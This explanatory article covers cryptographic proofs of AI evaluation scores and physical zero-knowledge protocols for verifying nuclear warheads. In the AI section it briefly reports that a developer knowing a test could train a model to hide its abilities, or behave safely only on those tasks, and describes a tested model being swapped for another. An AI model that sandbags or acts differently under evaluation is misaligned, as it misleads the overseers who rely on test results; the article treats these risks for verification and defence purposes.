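# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation for proving AI evaluation results

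## What has to be proved, and what has to stay hidden?

An AI evaluation tests a trained model by running it on a set of inputs and scoring the outputs by a stated rule. Companies quote the scores when they sell a model, and safety reviewers rely on them. Outsiders can seldom check a published score for a commercial model because the developer keeps the weights secret. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learns in training and that determine how it behaves.

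Since the 1980s, cryptographers have had a tool for this kind of problem called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI evaluations, where users otherwise have to trust the results a developer reports. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check quickly.) Physicists have also designed physical zero-knowledge proofs for inspecting nuclear warheads. A related technique, secure multiparty computation, lets two parties compute a result from inputs that neither shows to the other.

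The running example is a developer who has a secret language model and claims that it answers at least 475 of 500 test questions correctly. An inspector wants to be certain of the score. The developer wants to keep the weights hidden, and the inspector may want to keep the questions hidden too, in order to reuse them next year.

Proving evaluation results is hard mainly because some information has to stay secret. *zkComposer* (2026), a paper on proofs of model outputs, points out that if the weights were revealed, users could rerun the model and check its answers.

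### The claim as an exact statement

"The model passed the test" is too loose to prove, since it leaves open which model, which test and who decides what counts as correct. So call the weights W, and write f for the architecture, the fixed layout of operations into which the weights go. Running the model on a question x (the usual term is inference) gives the answer f(x, W). The test is a list of 500 pairs (x, y), where y is the accepted answer. The scoring rule s gives 1 if the model's answer matches y and 0 if it does not. The developer's claim then reads:

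> The developer knows weights W such that H(W) = h and s(f(x₁, W), y₁) + … + s(f(x₅₀₀, W), y₅₀₀) ≥ 475.

H(W) is a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that a fixed public procedure computes from them, and h is the value the developer has published. South and colleagues set up the problem in nearly this form, with the developer publishing either the individual answers or a total, along with the fingerprint and a proof that links the results to it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about the training of language models, makes the same division between public and secret. The architecture, the test, the commitment to the weights and the claimed value are public, while the weights and all intermediate results of the calculation stay secret.

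In cryptography, a commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. It is binding, meaning the developer cannot later produce different weights that match the same fingerprint. It is also hiding, meaning the inspector cannot work out the weights from the fingerprint. This is roughly like leaving a locked box on the inspector's desk while the developer keeps the key. If the developer hands over the fingerprint h before seeing any questions, it cannot later tune the weights to those questions without changing the fingerprint. An inspector can commit to the list of questions in the same way, which prevents it from swapping in harder ones later.

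The claim begins with "the developer knows" because it would have almost no content if it began with "there exist". A fingerprint is far shorter than a list of billions of numbers, so an enormous number of sets of weights share each fingerprint, and some of them would presumably pass the test. Nobody can find them with any feasible amount of computing, so a claim to know such weights still has content. ZKProof (2022), a reference document maintained by a community of cryptographers, separates claims of knowledge from claims of mere membership for similar technical reasons. It also supplies the standard vocabulary. The public items form the instance, the secret W is the witness, and the relation is the rule that decides whether a witness fits an instance.

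### Four properties that come apart

An inspector who asks for "a verified score" may mean any of four things, and a method can provide one without the others.

Correctness of the computation means that the total came from running f with W on all 500 questions and applying s. This rules out the crudest fraud, in which a company makes up a score. South and colleagues give the example of a provider who falsely claims that a model scores 100% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Correctness doesn't rule out selective reporting, though, because a company can compute many scores correctly and publish only the best. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which one leading lab tried 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, and published the top scorer.

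The proof must also be tied to a particular model, because a developer could run the test honestly on one model and then serve customers another, perhaps a cheaper one. South and colleagues call this the Volkswagen scenario, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in official tests than on the road. In their example, a vendor trains a model to be safe at some loss of performance, reports the safety results, and then serves the version without the safety training. Checking answers against the tested model's fingerprint would expose the switch, but only if the checks continue after the test. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which the provider publishes the fingerprint once and then sends each user, along with the answer, a proof that the fingerprinted model produced it. If the developer gives only one proof, on the day of the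 test, the inspector learns about the tested model but not whether customers are served the same one.

Trask and colleagues say developers want to keep weights secret because the weights embody a massive capital investment and valuable intellectual property, and can be used for harm as well as good. A proof may hide every weight and still reveal something about the model. The system of South and colleagues implicitly reveals the general type of architecture, and *zkComposer*, like the earlier systems it builds on, assumes that the architecture is public. Publishing the model's answers can reveal more. If the developer publishes all 500, a competitor can use them to train a copycat model. An outside critic can also search them for faults the test wasn't meant to measure, such as lower accuracy for some groups of people. An inspector may welcome that scrutiny even if the developer dislikes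 it. Publishing only the total reveals less, and publishing only that the total is at least 475 reveals even less.

Test questions have to stay hidden because a model that has already seen them can get a misleading score. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare such a model to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. Models can be exposed to the questions by accident or on purpose. Trask and colleagues report that Xu and co-workers found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Leaked questions can also be used to lower a score, which would be the natural way to cheat on a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is a pass. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for verification devices attached to AI chips, warns that a developer who knows a test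 could train a model to hide its abilities on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

It also matters who the questions are hidden from. South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, for which the developer publishes only a fingerprint of the test data. They concede that such a score is "information-free in a vacuum", because readers cannot tell what the test measured, but it does allow a fair comparison of two models on the same test. The fingerprint hides the questions from the public but not from the developer, who needs them to compute the proof.

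### Why one side has to take a risk

Running a test requires having the weights and the questions on the same computer, which usually belongs to one of the two parties.

The test usually runs on the developer's computers. The inspector sends the questions through the model's API, the interface that other programs use to query it, and they arrive in plain text. The developer may promise to keep no logs, and a contract may back the promise. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, grant that such safeguards have long kept outside test questions confidential. But they worry that the inspector still has to trust the developer not to let the questions into any future training run, even by accident.

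The alternative is to send the weights to the inspector. Some evaluators do need and receive direct access for particular high-stakes tests, such as studying a model's internal activity. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* announces a 2026 pilot that kept both the weights and the benchmark secret, and argues that every earlier AI evaluation had left one side carrying the risk. That is a fair description of evaluations of secret models, but not of open-weight models, which anyone can download and test in private.

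The usual arrangements do as follows on the four properties.

| Arrangement | Correct total? | Weights hidden from the inspector? | Questions hidden from the developer? | Tied to one model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test and reports the score | On trust | Yes | No | On trust |
| Inspector sends questions through the API | Yes, for whichever model answered | Yes | No | No |
| Developer sends the weights to the inspector | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for that copy |

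### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

The best-known illustration of a zero-knowledge proof comes from *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson. Inside a cave with one entrance, the path forks into a left and a right passage. Both look like dead ends, but a wall between them slides open for anyone who speaks the magic words. Mick Ali wants to convince a television reporter that he knows the words without revealing them.

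Mick goes in alone and walks down one of the passages. The reporter then comes as far as the fork, flips a coin and calls out which side Mick must come out of. If Mick knows the words, he can always obey, passing through the wall when he has to. An impostor can obey only if he happened to pick that side, which has a chance of 1/2. They repeat this with a new coin flip each time. An impostor's chance of passing all n rounds is (1/2)^n, which is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and one in a trillion after the 40 they play in the story.

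A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties, and the cave has all of them. ZKProof defines them along these lines:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a verifier who follows the protocol will not accept it, except with a very small probability, such as the (1/2)^n of the cave.
- Zero knowledge: if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier learns that it is true and nothing else that is confidential.

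Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the secret could have produced a convincing imitation of everything the verifier saw. The cave story shows why such a proof gives nothing away. A rival reporter hires an actor who does not know the words, films him in the cave, discards the half of the scenes that go wrong and keeps shooting until he has forty good ones. A court then compares his tape with the genuine one and cannot tell them apart. The rival made his tape without the secret, so it cannot contain the secret, and neither can the genuine tape.

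The first reporter was convinced because he had flipped the coins himself, but he could not convince the judges with his tape. An inspector who has to report to a ministry or a treaty body would have the same problem. Non-interactive proofs are attractive partly because they avoid it. The prover sends a single message that anyone can check later.

In the running example, the developer is the prover and the inspector is the verifier. Completeness means that a developer whose model reaches 475 can convince the inspector. Soundness means that a developer whose committed model got 474 right fails just as surely as one whose model got 100. According to *zkLLMPoT*, soundness also rules out substituting other weights for the committed ones, changing the declared architecture, and claiming a value that the committed weights do not reach on the public test. Zero knowledge means that the inspector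 learns that the claim holds but nothing else about W.

These guarantees have conditions. Philippe, Barak and Glaser's *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* seeks to convince an inspector that an object is a nuclear weapon without revealing anything about its design. It stresses that each guarantee protects only a party that follows the protocol. A reporter who lets Mick know the coin flips in advance loses soundness, and a prover who departs from the protocol may leak the secret. Soundness can also depend on how much computing power a cheat has. ZKProof notes that cryptographers, strictly speaking, reserve the word "proof" for systems that hold even against a cheat with unlimited computing power. Systems that hold only against a cheat with realistic computing power are called "arguments", although most writers, including ZKProof, call both kinds proofs.

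### When the inspector has a secret too

In the cave example, only the prover has a secret. If the inspector also wants to hide the questions from the developer, neither side can do the whole calculation alone.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) covers this case. It is a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only that result. The classic example is the millionaires' problem, in which two rich people want to know who has more money without revealing how much either has. The standard definition of security compares a protocol with an imaginary, perfectly honest accountant who collects everyone's inputs in private, computes the result, announces it and forgets the rest. An MPC protocol is secure if taking part in it is no more dangerous than using that accountant. In the running example, the developer would put in the weights, the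 inspector would put in the 500 pairs, and the protocol would output only the score, or just the word "pass".

Like the perfect accountant, MPC accepts whatever inputs people provide. A developer could put in the weights of a different, better-behaved model, so tying the result to a particular model takes a further check, for example against the fingerprint h. MPC also doesn't prevent the result itself from revealing too much. If two colleagues compute their average salary, each can work out the other's salary from the result. A bare "pass" on 500 questions reveals very little, but a protocol that returned every answer in full would give the inspector the same material for a copycat model as before. Some protocols keep the inputs private only if both parties follow the instructions and do no more than try to learn what they can from the messages. Others also protect against a party that actively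 cheats.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) surveys ways to give outside evaluators safe access to general-purpose AI models and sorts the tools by what each protects. It puts MPC under input privacy, along with homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. It lists zero-knowledge proofs under both output privacy and the checking of results. Comparing a model's fingerprint before the test counts as a check on inputs, since it catches a developer who submits a substitute model.

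Trask and colleagues also list secure enclaves among the tools for private inputs. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that hides its contents from the machine's owner. It can also issue a signed report of which software it is running, which is known as remote attestation. Its guarantee depends on the chip's manufacturer as well as on mathematics. They say the manufacturer and the company that operates the computer would have to collude to break it.

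## How can an inspector compare warheads without measuring their design?

Arms control has a version of this problem in which the secret is a physical object. Treaties between the United States and Russia have relied mainly on counting missiles, submarines and bombers and inferring the number of warheads from them, as Yan and Glaser (2015) explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check each one. In 2014, no treaty used any method for checking what was inside a warhead, according to that year's Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory press release, *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament*.

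Wellerstein (2016), in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, explains that a country with warheads waiting to be dismantled could hand over barrels with no warheads in them, get credit for destroying the contents and keep the real weapons. The inspector cannot open the barrels, and is not allowed to know how much plutonium or uranium a real warhead contains or how its parts fit together. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is unsure whether the United States and Russia have any design secrets left to learn from each other. He thinks a stronger argument for secrecy is that an enemy who knew a warhead's exact composition might be able to disable it. Other nuclear powers would also have more to learn.

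The inspector therefore has to become confident that an object is a genuine warhead while learning nothing else about it.

### Why neither side trusts a sealed box

The older answer is an electronic information barrier. A detector measures radiation from the object, a computer in a closed box analyses the data, and the inspector sees only a green light or a red one. Some barriers check for agreed attributes, such as the presence of plutonium above a minimum mass. Others compare the object with a reference warhead, known as a template. Attribute checks can do without a reference warhead, but they are easier to cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 paper, point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. (The host is the country that owns the warhead.)

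Both sides have to trust the box. The host must check that it leaks no classified data, which specialists call certification. The inspector must check that the green light comes from a genuine measurement, which they call authentication. Philippe and colleagues observe that the host usually supplies the equipment, which makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult.

In *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop co-sponsored by the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), the same group describes several ways to rig the electronics. A host could tamper with a chip during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping. The inspector could ask for ten copies, choose one at random for the inspection and take the other nine apart, which would expose a circuit that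 the host had swapped. But that might miss a chip that misbehaves only at a certain temperature. The inspector also couldn't examine the box again after the inspection, because it would have processed classified data.

The host may also distrust the equipment. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* notes that an inspector could use the device to siphon off sensitive data. Philippe and colleagues nevertheless think that inspector-supplied equipment may be more promising than people assume. In the procedure they sketch, the host runs the inspector's box, keeps it permanently and can test it to destruction before releasing the result. There is still a risk that the box secretly ran a different test, because a series of passes and fails can encode other information.

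Britain and Norway jointly built two prototype barriers. The INMM paper treats their work as evidence that strong barriers are possible, but expresses doubt that such barriers could satisfy a truly sceptical host and inspector. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system. These critics were all proposing alternatives, but the inspector's disadvantage follows from the procedure itself.

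### Marbles in cups

Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, found a different approach over lunch with the computer scientist David Dobkin. Glaser said he wanted to verify warheads without learning anything about them, and Dobkin replied that computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof. Glaser then worked with Boaz Barak, a cryptographer, and Robert Goldston, a fusion physicist, and they published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* in *Nature* in 2014. The paper's central idea is to avoid measuring the secret, so that there is no secret data to hide afterwards.

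An analogy with marbles shows how this can work. A host has two cups, each holding 30 marbles, and wants to prove to an inspector that the numbers are equal without revealing them. Before the inspector arrives, the host puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets and covers them. The inspector decides which cup goes into which bucket, the host pours, and the inspector counts 100 marbles in each. The host would have prepared the buckets to reach 100 whatever number the cups held, so the count reveals nothing about that number.

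Suppose the host is cheating, with 30 marbles in one cup and 20 in the other. If both buckets hold 70, the totals are 100 and 90, and the inspector catches the host. The host does better to put 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other. If the inspector then pairs the 30 with the 70 and the 20 with the 80, both totals are 100 and the cheating goes undetected. With the other pairing, the totals are 110 and 90. The host has to fill the buckets before the inspector chooses the pairing, so it can't get better than even odds of passing.

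The inspector and host can repeat the game with freshly filled buckets. As in the cave, a cheat's chance of going undetected halves with every round. If the host cheats every time, the inspector has a 50% chance of catching it after one round, 75% after two and about 97% after five. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), the slides for a talk at Los Alamos, gives the five-round figure as 95%.

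One round has a 50% chance of catching a cheat. Philippe and colleagues describe this figure as the probability that the two objects are identical, but that probability also depends on how suspicious the inspector was beforehand.

### From marbles to neutrons

In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of marbles. A source beams high-energy neutrons at the object, and an array of detectors behind it counts how many get through. Some parts of the object stop more neutrons than others, so the counts form a radiograph, a picture much like an X-ray. A radiograph of a warhead would reveal its design. In the protocol, the host therefore preloads the detectors with the "negative" of that picture, and the measurement brings every detector up to the same total, which reveals nothing about the design.

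Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the steps in 2013. In outline, with one reference warhead and one item to test, they are:

1. The parties take a reference warhead, chosen at random, from a site where the host keeps weapons ready for use. They seal it and the test item in containers. (Making sure that the reference is itself genuine is a separate problem.)
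2. They agree on a total count, N. A natural choice is the number a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to measure.
4. The host works out how many neutrons each detector would record behind a genuine warhead. It secretly preloads the detector with the difference, so that preload + expected count = N.
5. The host presents the detectors in pairs, under opaque covers. For each pair, the inspector chooses which detector goes with the reference and which with the test item.
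6. The parties expose both items to the neutron beam, and the detectors add the new counts to their preloads.
7. The inspector reads the detectors. If the items match and the host has been honest, every detector shows about N.

Suppose N is 1,000 and one detector sits behind a part of the warhead that lets 400 neutrons register. The host preloads it with 600. If a fake made of a different material lets 500 register in the same place, the detector ends up at 1,100. Random variation for a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, the square root of 1,000, so an excess of 100 would be suspicious even in a single detector. The host could preload the detector with 500 to hide the excess, but this works only if the inspector pairs that detector with the fake.

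The detectors are tubes of gel filled with microscopic droplets, and they contain no electronics. Some of the droplets turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The bubbles last long enough for the host to preload a detector before the inspection, and anyone can count them afterwards. The inspector can also test the detectors after use, which an information barrier does not allow.

The 2012 version hid the count differently. The host filled ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. The inspector opened nine pairs to check that they matched, then used the tenth for the cups and compared the two totals with each other. That version needed hypothetical detectors that would keep only certain digits of a count, whereas topping up to an agreed total works with detectors that accumulate bubbles.

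*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes a review of the protocol by a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The panel considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of the most important parts of the scheme, since it gives the inspector a real role while the host keeps control of the measurement. The panel also thought the method was closer to template matching than to a zero-knowledge proof as cryptographers use the term. A flat result shows that two objects are alike, but the inspector can't conclude that either is a warhead without already trusting the reference, since two empty containers would also match.

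The panel also worried about time. It estimated that each measurement could take anywhere from tens of minutes to hours, so an inspector could not repeat the test hundreds of times as a computer can. It asked how quickly confidence would grow if the host presented a whole batch at once. Philippe and colleagues consider a batch of 25 items and one reference. The host prepares 26 sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector assigns them at random. A host who includes one fake and prepares one set of detectors to match it succeeds only if the inspector assigns that set to the fake. The chance of this is 1 in 26, so the inspector catches the cheat 96% of the time in a single pass.

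Faking two items would be much riskier for the host, because the chance of both special sets landing on the fakes is only 1 in 325. But if all 25 items are fake, the host's chance of success is again 1 in 26, because only the one honest set has to land on the reference. Faking every item is therefore no riskier than faking one, and the inspector has to plan for it.

These figures assume that the measurement always detects a mismatch. If it misses one mismatch in ten, and the batch has ten items including the reference, the host escapes detection 19% of the time. The host gets a lucky assignment in 10% of cases, and the measurement misses the mismatch in a tenth of the remaining 90%. Repeating the test lowers the host's chance of escaping.

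### Why the noise has to be right

Unlike the number of marbles in a cup, neutron counts vary at random. A detector that records 400 on average may record 385 in one run and 420 in the next. These counts follow the Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events, in which the variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) equals the mean. The amount of scatter can therefore reveal the count that the preload is meant to hide.

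Suppose the host preloads one detector with exactly 600 bubbles and another with exactly 200. Behind a genuine warhead, both totals average 1,000, but their variances differ. Because the preloads are fixed, the variance comes only from the random count added during each run, and it is 400 for the first detector and 800 for the second. After enough runs, an inspector could estimate the variance at each position and map those variances to recover the radiograph.

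So the preload has to be random too. Adding two independent Poisson counts gives another Poisson count, and its mean and variance are the sums of theirs. A preload averaging 600 and a measurement averaging 400 give a total with a mean and variance of 1,000, and so do averages of 200 and 800. Every detector then gives readings like those of one that stood in an empty beam. The inspector could have produced similar readings with a random-number generator, much as the rival reporter produced his tape of the cave, so the readings cannot contain the secret. The host can get this randomness by preloading the detectors with neutrons.

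This works only if nobody can tell an old bubble from a new one, which Glaser told Physics World was one of the things the experiments had to test. The beam also has to deliver the agreed dose. Marleau and colleagues give the extreme case in which the source never switches on, so the inspector sees the preload and therefore the whole negative image. Even a slight misalignment can reveal information if it is repeated in every run. Each reading may look like pure noise, but the average over many runs gradually shows the object's edges.

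A failed test also leaks information. In the marble game, an inspector who sees totals of 110 and 90 learns that the cups differ by 10. In a real inspection, a mismatch would leave part of an image in the detectors. The designers consider this a deterrent, because a cheating host risks exposing its own secrets. "I may get away with it once, but over time it will fail," Glaser said in an interview for Davinroy's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. But an honest host who puts a detector in the wrong place runs the same risk. The inspector also has a legitimate reason to want a failed test, since the Sandia panel expected that any inspection system would have to be shown to reject a fake.

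One partial remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone reads them. The inspector would still see that some counts were wrong, but not where they belonged in the picture. Glaser and Goldston suggest another remedy, a physical commitment in which someone photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private. If they contain no stray information, the host releases them and the inspector checks them against the photographs. The film prevents the host from altering the detectors, but the host could still refuse to release a result it disliked.

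### What the simulations could detect

The 2014 evidence came entirely from computer simulations that tracked neutrons through an object and into the detectors. They modelled a real object, the British Test Object, which is a ball about 19 centimetres across with concentric rings of metal and other materials. It contains no nuclear material, and weapons laboratories use it to calibrate imaging systems.

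The researchers simulated two kinds of cheating, replacing the tungsten rings with lead ones and removing a segment containing 7% of the tungsten. The matching object gave a flat image with only random speckle, while the altered ones left visible traces.

In their 2013 simulations of the lead swap, Glaser and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of genuine items would fail and be retested. With an agreed total of 1,000, a simple test based on squared deviations needed readings from 60 to 65 detectors to miss fewer than 1% of the fakes. Other statistical tests needed up to about 150 detectors.

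Smaller changes were much harder to detect. The INMM paper reports that a total count of 1,000 could be enough to expose the removal or replacement of a large amount of material. But if lead replaced only 7% of the tungsten, in one spot, the inspector might need a count of 32,000 to detect it 95% of the time. Higher counts help because relative noise falls with the square root of the count, from about 3% at 1,000 to about 0.6% at 32,000. The researchers considered the estimate conservative because it left out additional detectors placed to the side of the object.

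A simulation cannot show whether real detectors and a real neutron beam would be stable enough. In the laboratory's press release, Steve Fetter, a former White House official, called the approach elegant but said the main question was whether anyone could make it work in practice.

### The Princeton experiment

Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico led the first physical test at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern under a hood to stand in for warheads. Steel stops more neutrons than aluminium, so each pattern casts a different neutron shadow. A row of seven bubble detectors behind the cubes recorded this shadow in one dimension.

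The team first acted as the host. They measured the reference pattern, calculated its complement and preloaded the detectors by exposing them to the neutron source with nothing in the way. Then they put either a matching or an altered pattern under the hood and exposed the detectors again.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, in *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, reported early results with an agreed total of only 154 bubbles. They compared the task to watching a game of cups and balls and working out whether the ball has moved without learning where it is. Even with so few bubbles, they could detect a pattern with its left and right sides swapped, and one with a steel cube added or removed. They had to average five runs to detect an aluminium cube in place of a steel one.

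For the full results, published in 2016, the team repeated each of five scenarios ten times and added the counts, which raised the effective total to about 1,200. The score in the table measures how much the seven readings differed from the agreed total, relative to the expected noise. Noise alone should give a score of about 7.

| Pattern under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score at least as high |
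|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right sides swapped | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two separate fakes) | 133 and 88 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

As the theory predicts, the matching pattern gave readings scattered around the agreed total, with no visible trace of the cubes. Three of the fakes were unmistakable. The result for the fourth depends on the threshold the parties agreed on beforehand, since it would fail at 5% and pass at 1%. Even at about 1.3%, the lowest threshold that would catch it, the test would also flag about five in every 400 genuine warheads. The team concluded that differences this small call for a stricter criterion or repeated tests.

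The experiment tested the physical comparison more than the whole protocol. In all five scenarios, the team preloaded the detectors with the complement of the reference pattern, so it never tested a fake against a preload made to match it. The inspector's random choice guards against that kind of cheating, and this defence rests on probability, so confirming it doesn't require a neutron experiment. The team also used a single viewing angle and no nuclear material. A real inspection would have to distinguish different isotopic mixtures of the same element, and the team was considering a second, lower-energy neutron source to do this.

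Princeton University (2016) listed several practical questions that remained open. These included how to prepare and store the preloaded detectors so that the inspector trusts them and learns nothing from them, and whether anyone could safely fire neutrons at a real warhead where countries keep them. Others were how the parties would obtain the warhead for the measurement and how they would confirm what it was.

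## What other physical protocols have been tried, and where do they fall short?

The Princeton protocol has trouble distinguishing isotopes, versions of an element whose atoms differ slightly in mass. Fast neutrons pass through plutonium isotopes in much the same way, so a host might pass off a core of reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to obtain, as weapons-grade. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT, 2016) proposed a system that can tell isotopes apart. It measures the warhead, but a metal foil scrambles the signal before any detector records it.

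### A measurement scrambled by a foil

The method relies on an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence. An atomic nucleus can absorb a photon and emit it again, but only at certain energies, and each isotope has its own set. An inspection goes roughly as follows:

1. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead. Each isotope removes photons at its own energies, and a thicker layer removes more of them.
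2. The rest of the beam strikes the foil. The host has made it from the same isotopes as the warhead, in amounts that the inspector does not know.
3. The foil absorbs some of the remaining photons at those energies and re-emits them towards the detectors. Lead shielding blocks the detectors' view of the warhead itself.
4. The inspector compares the reading for the test item with the reading for a reference warhead, taken with the same foil.

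Leaving out some complications, the reading R at one energy is

> R = B × e^(−μD) × g(X)

where B is the strength of the beam, D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead and μ is how strongly the isotope absorbs. The last factor, g(X), is the share that a foil of thickness X sends to the detectors. The inspector knows neither D nor X. A reading of 100 could come from a thin layer behind which the host has put a thin foil, or from a thick layer with a thicker foil. But if the reference and the test item both give 100 with the same beam and foil, they contain the same thickness of the isotope. If the test item gives 130, some of the isotope is missing.

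Kemp and colleagues call the scrambled reading a hash, the computing term for a fingerprint such as H(W). The hash is supposed to be useless on its own, and it protects the secret without electronics or software.

Each reading adds up everything along one line through the object, so a host could rearrange the material along that line without changing the result. The inspector therefore measures both objects from several randomly chosen angles. *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (Murphy, 2016) reports that the team worked out mathematically which objects could fool the system, then designed the protocol so that any such object would be harder to build than a real warhead. In simulations of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements exposed a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time.

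### Tests on stand-ins

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reports the first experiment, which measured each object for about an hour rather than 21 seconds. The mock warhead was a stack of depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic, which stood in for explosives. The fakes used lead instead of uranium, with the mass per unit area matched to within 1%, so an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the swap.

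The table gives the difference between each object's uranium signal and that of its reference, in standard deviations.

| Object | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|
| Genuine stand-in, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| Lead in place of all the uranium (two runs) | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Thicker version, lead in place of all the uranium | 10.7 |
| Thicker version, lead in place of half the uranium | 4.6 |

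With an alarm threshold of 3, the test flags all four fakes and passes the genuine object. Vavrek and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5 for inspectors who especially want to avoid false alarms, but the half-lead fake would then pass. The genuine object's score of 1.7 came mostly from changes in the beam overnight, so a steadier beam would widen the gap between the scores of genuine objects and fakes.

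Real warheads are thicker than these stand-ins, and the weapon isotopes give weaker signals, so a measurement with the same equipment would take several orders of magnitude longer. The team estimates that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a far stronger beam and ten times as many detectors, would need 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one published uranium design. The hardest plutonium design would take about five hours. Their conclusion that such a facility could finish in under an hour therefore applies only to some designs.

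None of these fakes had the right materials in the wrong shape, but Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested one that did, using slow neutrons instead of photons. Isotopes also absorb slow neutrons at characteristic energies, and a detector can measure each neutron's energy from its time of flight. The host hides the object's contribution by putting a filter of secret composition in the beam.

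The experiment used molybdenum and tungsten to represent two isotopes of plutonium. The reference was a cylinder that was 90% molybdenum and 10% tungsten by length. Fake cylinders with 50:50 and 10:90 proportions each failed after about five minutes of measurement. Another fake, a rectangular block with the same layers as the reference, was indistinguishable from it head-on but failed when the team turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. A genuine cylinder passed at all three angles.

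Turning the object does not expose every fake, because two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii would give the same readings however the inspector turned them about their centres. Engel and Danagoulian suggest also shifting the object at random. They call for a proof that no other mixture of elements could imitate uranium or plutonium. Because a warhead's explosives block most slow neutrons, the host would first have to take the weapon apart and present the plutonium core by itself.

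### A definition for physical objects

*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) gave the first formal definition of what it means for such a protocol to reveal nothing. In a digital proof, the prover usually has secret knowledge, such as a model's weights. With a physical object, the host instead has access that the inspector lacks, because only the host may look inside the container.

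One definition of zero knowledge for physical inspections adapts the imaginary trusted party from multiparty computation. This party examines an object and announces only whether it has the agreed property. A protocol meets the definition if someone who heard only that announcement could simulate everything the inspector sees, just as someone could fake the tape in the cave example.

Fisch and colleagues divide a protocol into a logical layer and a physical layer so that they can apply mathematics to physical objects. For instance, they represent sealing marbles in a bin as a rule that only the person who sealed it knows the number of marbles, and anyone who forces it open is exposed as a cheat. Mathematicians can then prove what follows if seals work this way, while engineers have to determine whether a particular seal does.

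This approach exposed a small leak in Princeton's 2012 version, in which the host adds a random number of marbles to each bucket. Suppose the random number lies between 0 and 999 and each cup holds 30 marbles. The totals then range from 30 to 1,029. An inspector who sees a total of 30 learns that the cup held at most 30 marbles, and one who sees 1,029 learns that it held at least 30. Such revealing totals are rare, but over enough repetitions the inspector would learn how many marbles the cup held.

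Fisch and colleagues fix this by having the host prepare two pairs of bins, one with a random number r of marbles in each bin and the other with r + 1,000. The host uses whichever pair will end up with between 1,000 and 1,999 marbles per bin and destroys the other. If r is 400, the possible totals are 430 and 1,430, so the host uses the second pair. If r is 985, the totals are 1,015 and 2,015, so the host uses the first. Every total from 1,000 to 1,999 is equally likely whatever the cups held, so the inspector learns nothing from any number of repetitions. If the host prepares ten such sets and the inspector opens nine to check them, a cheating host succeeds at most 5% of the time.

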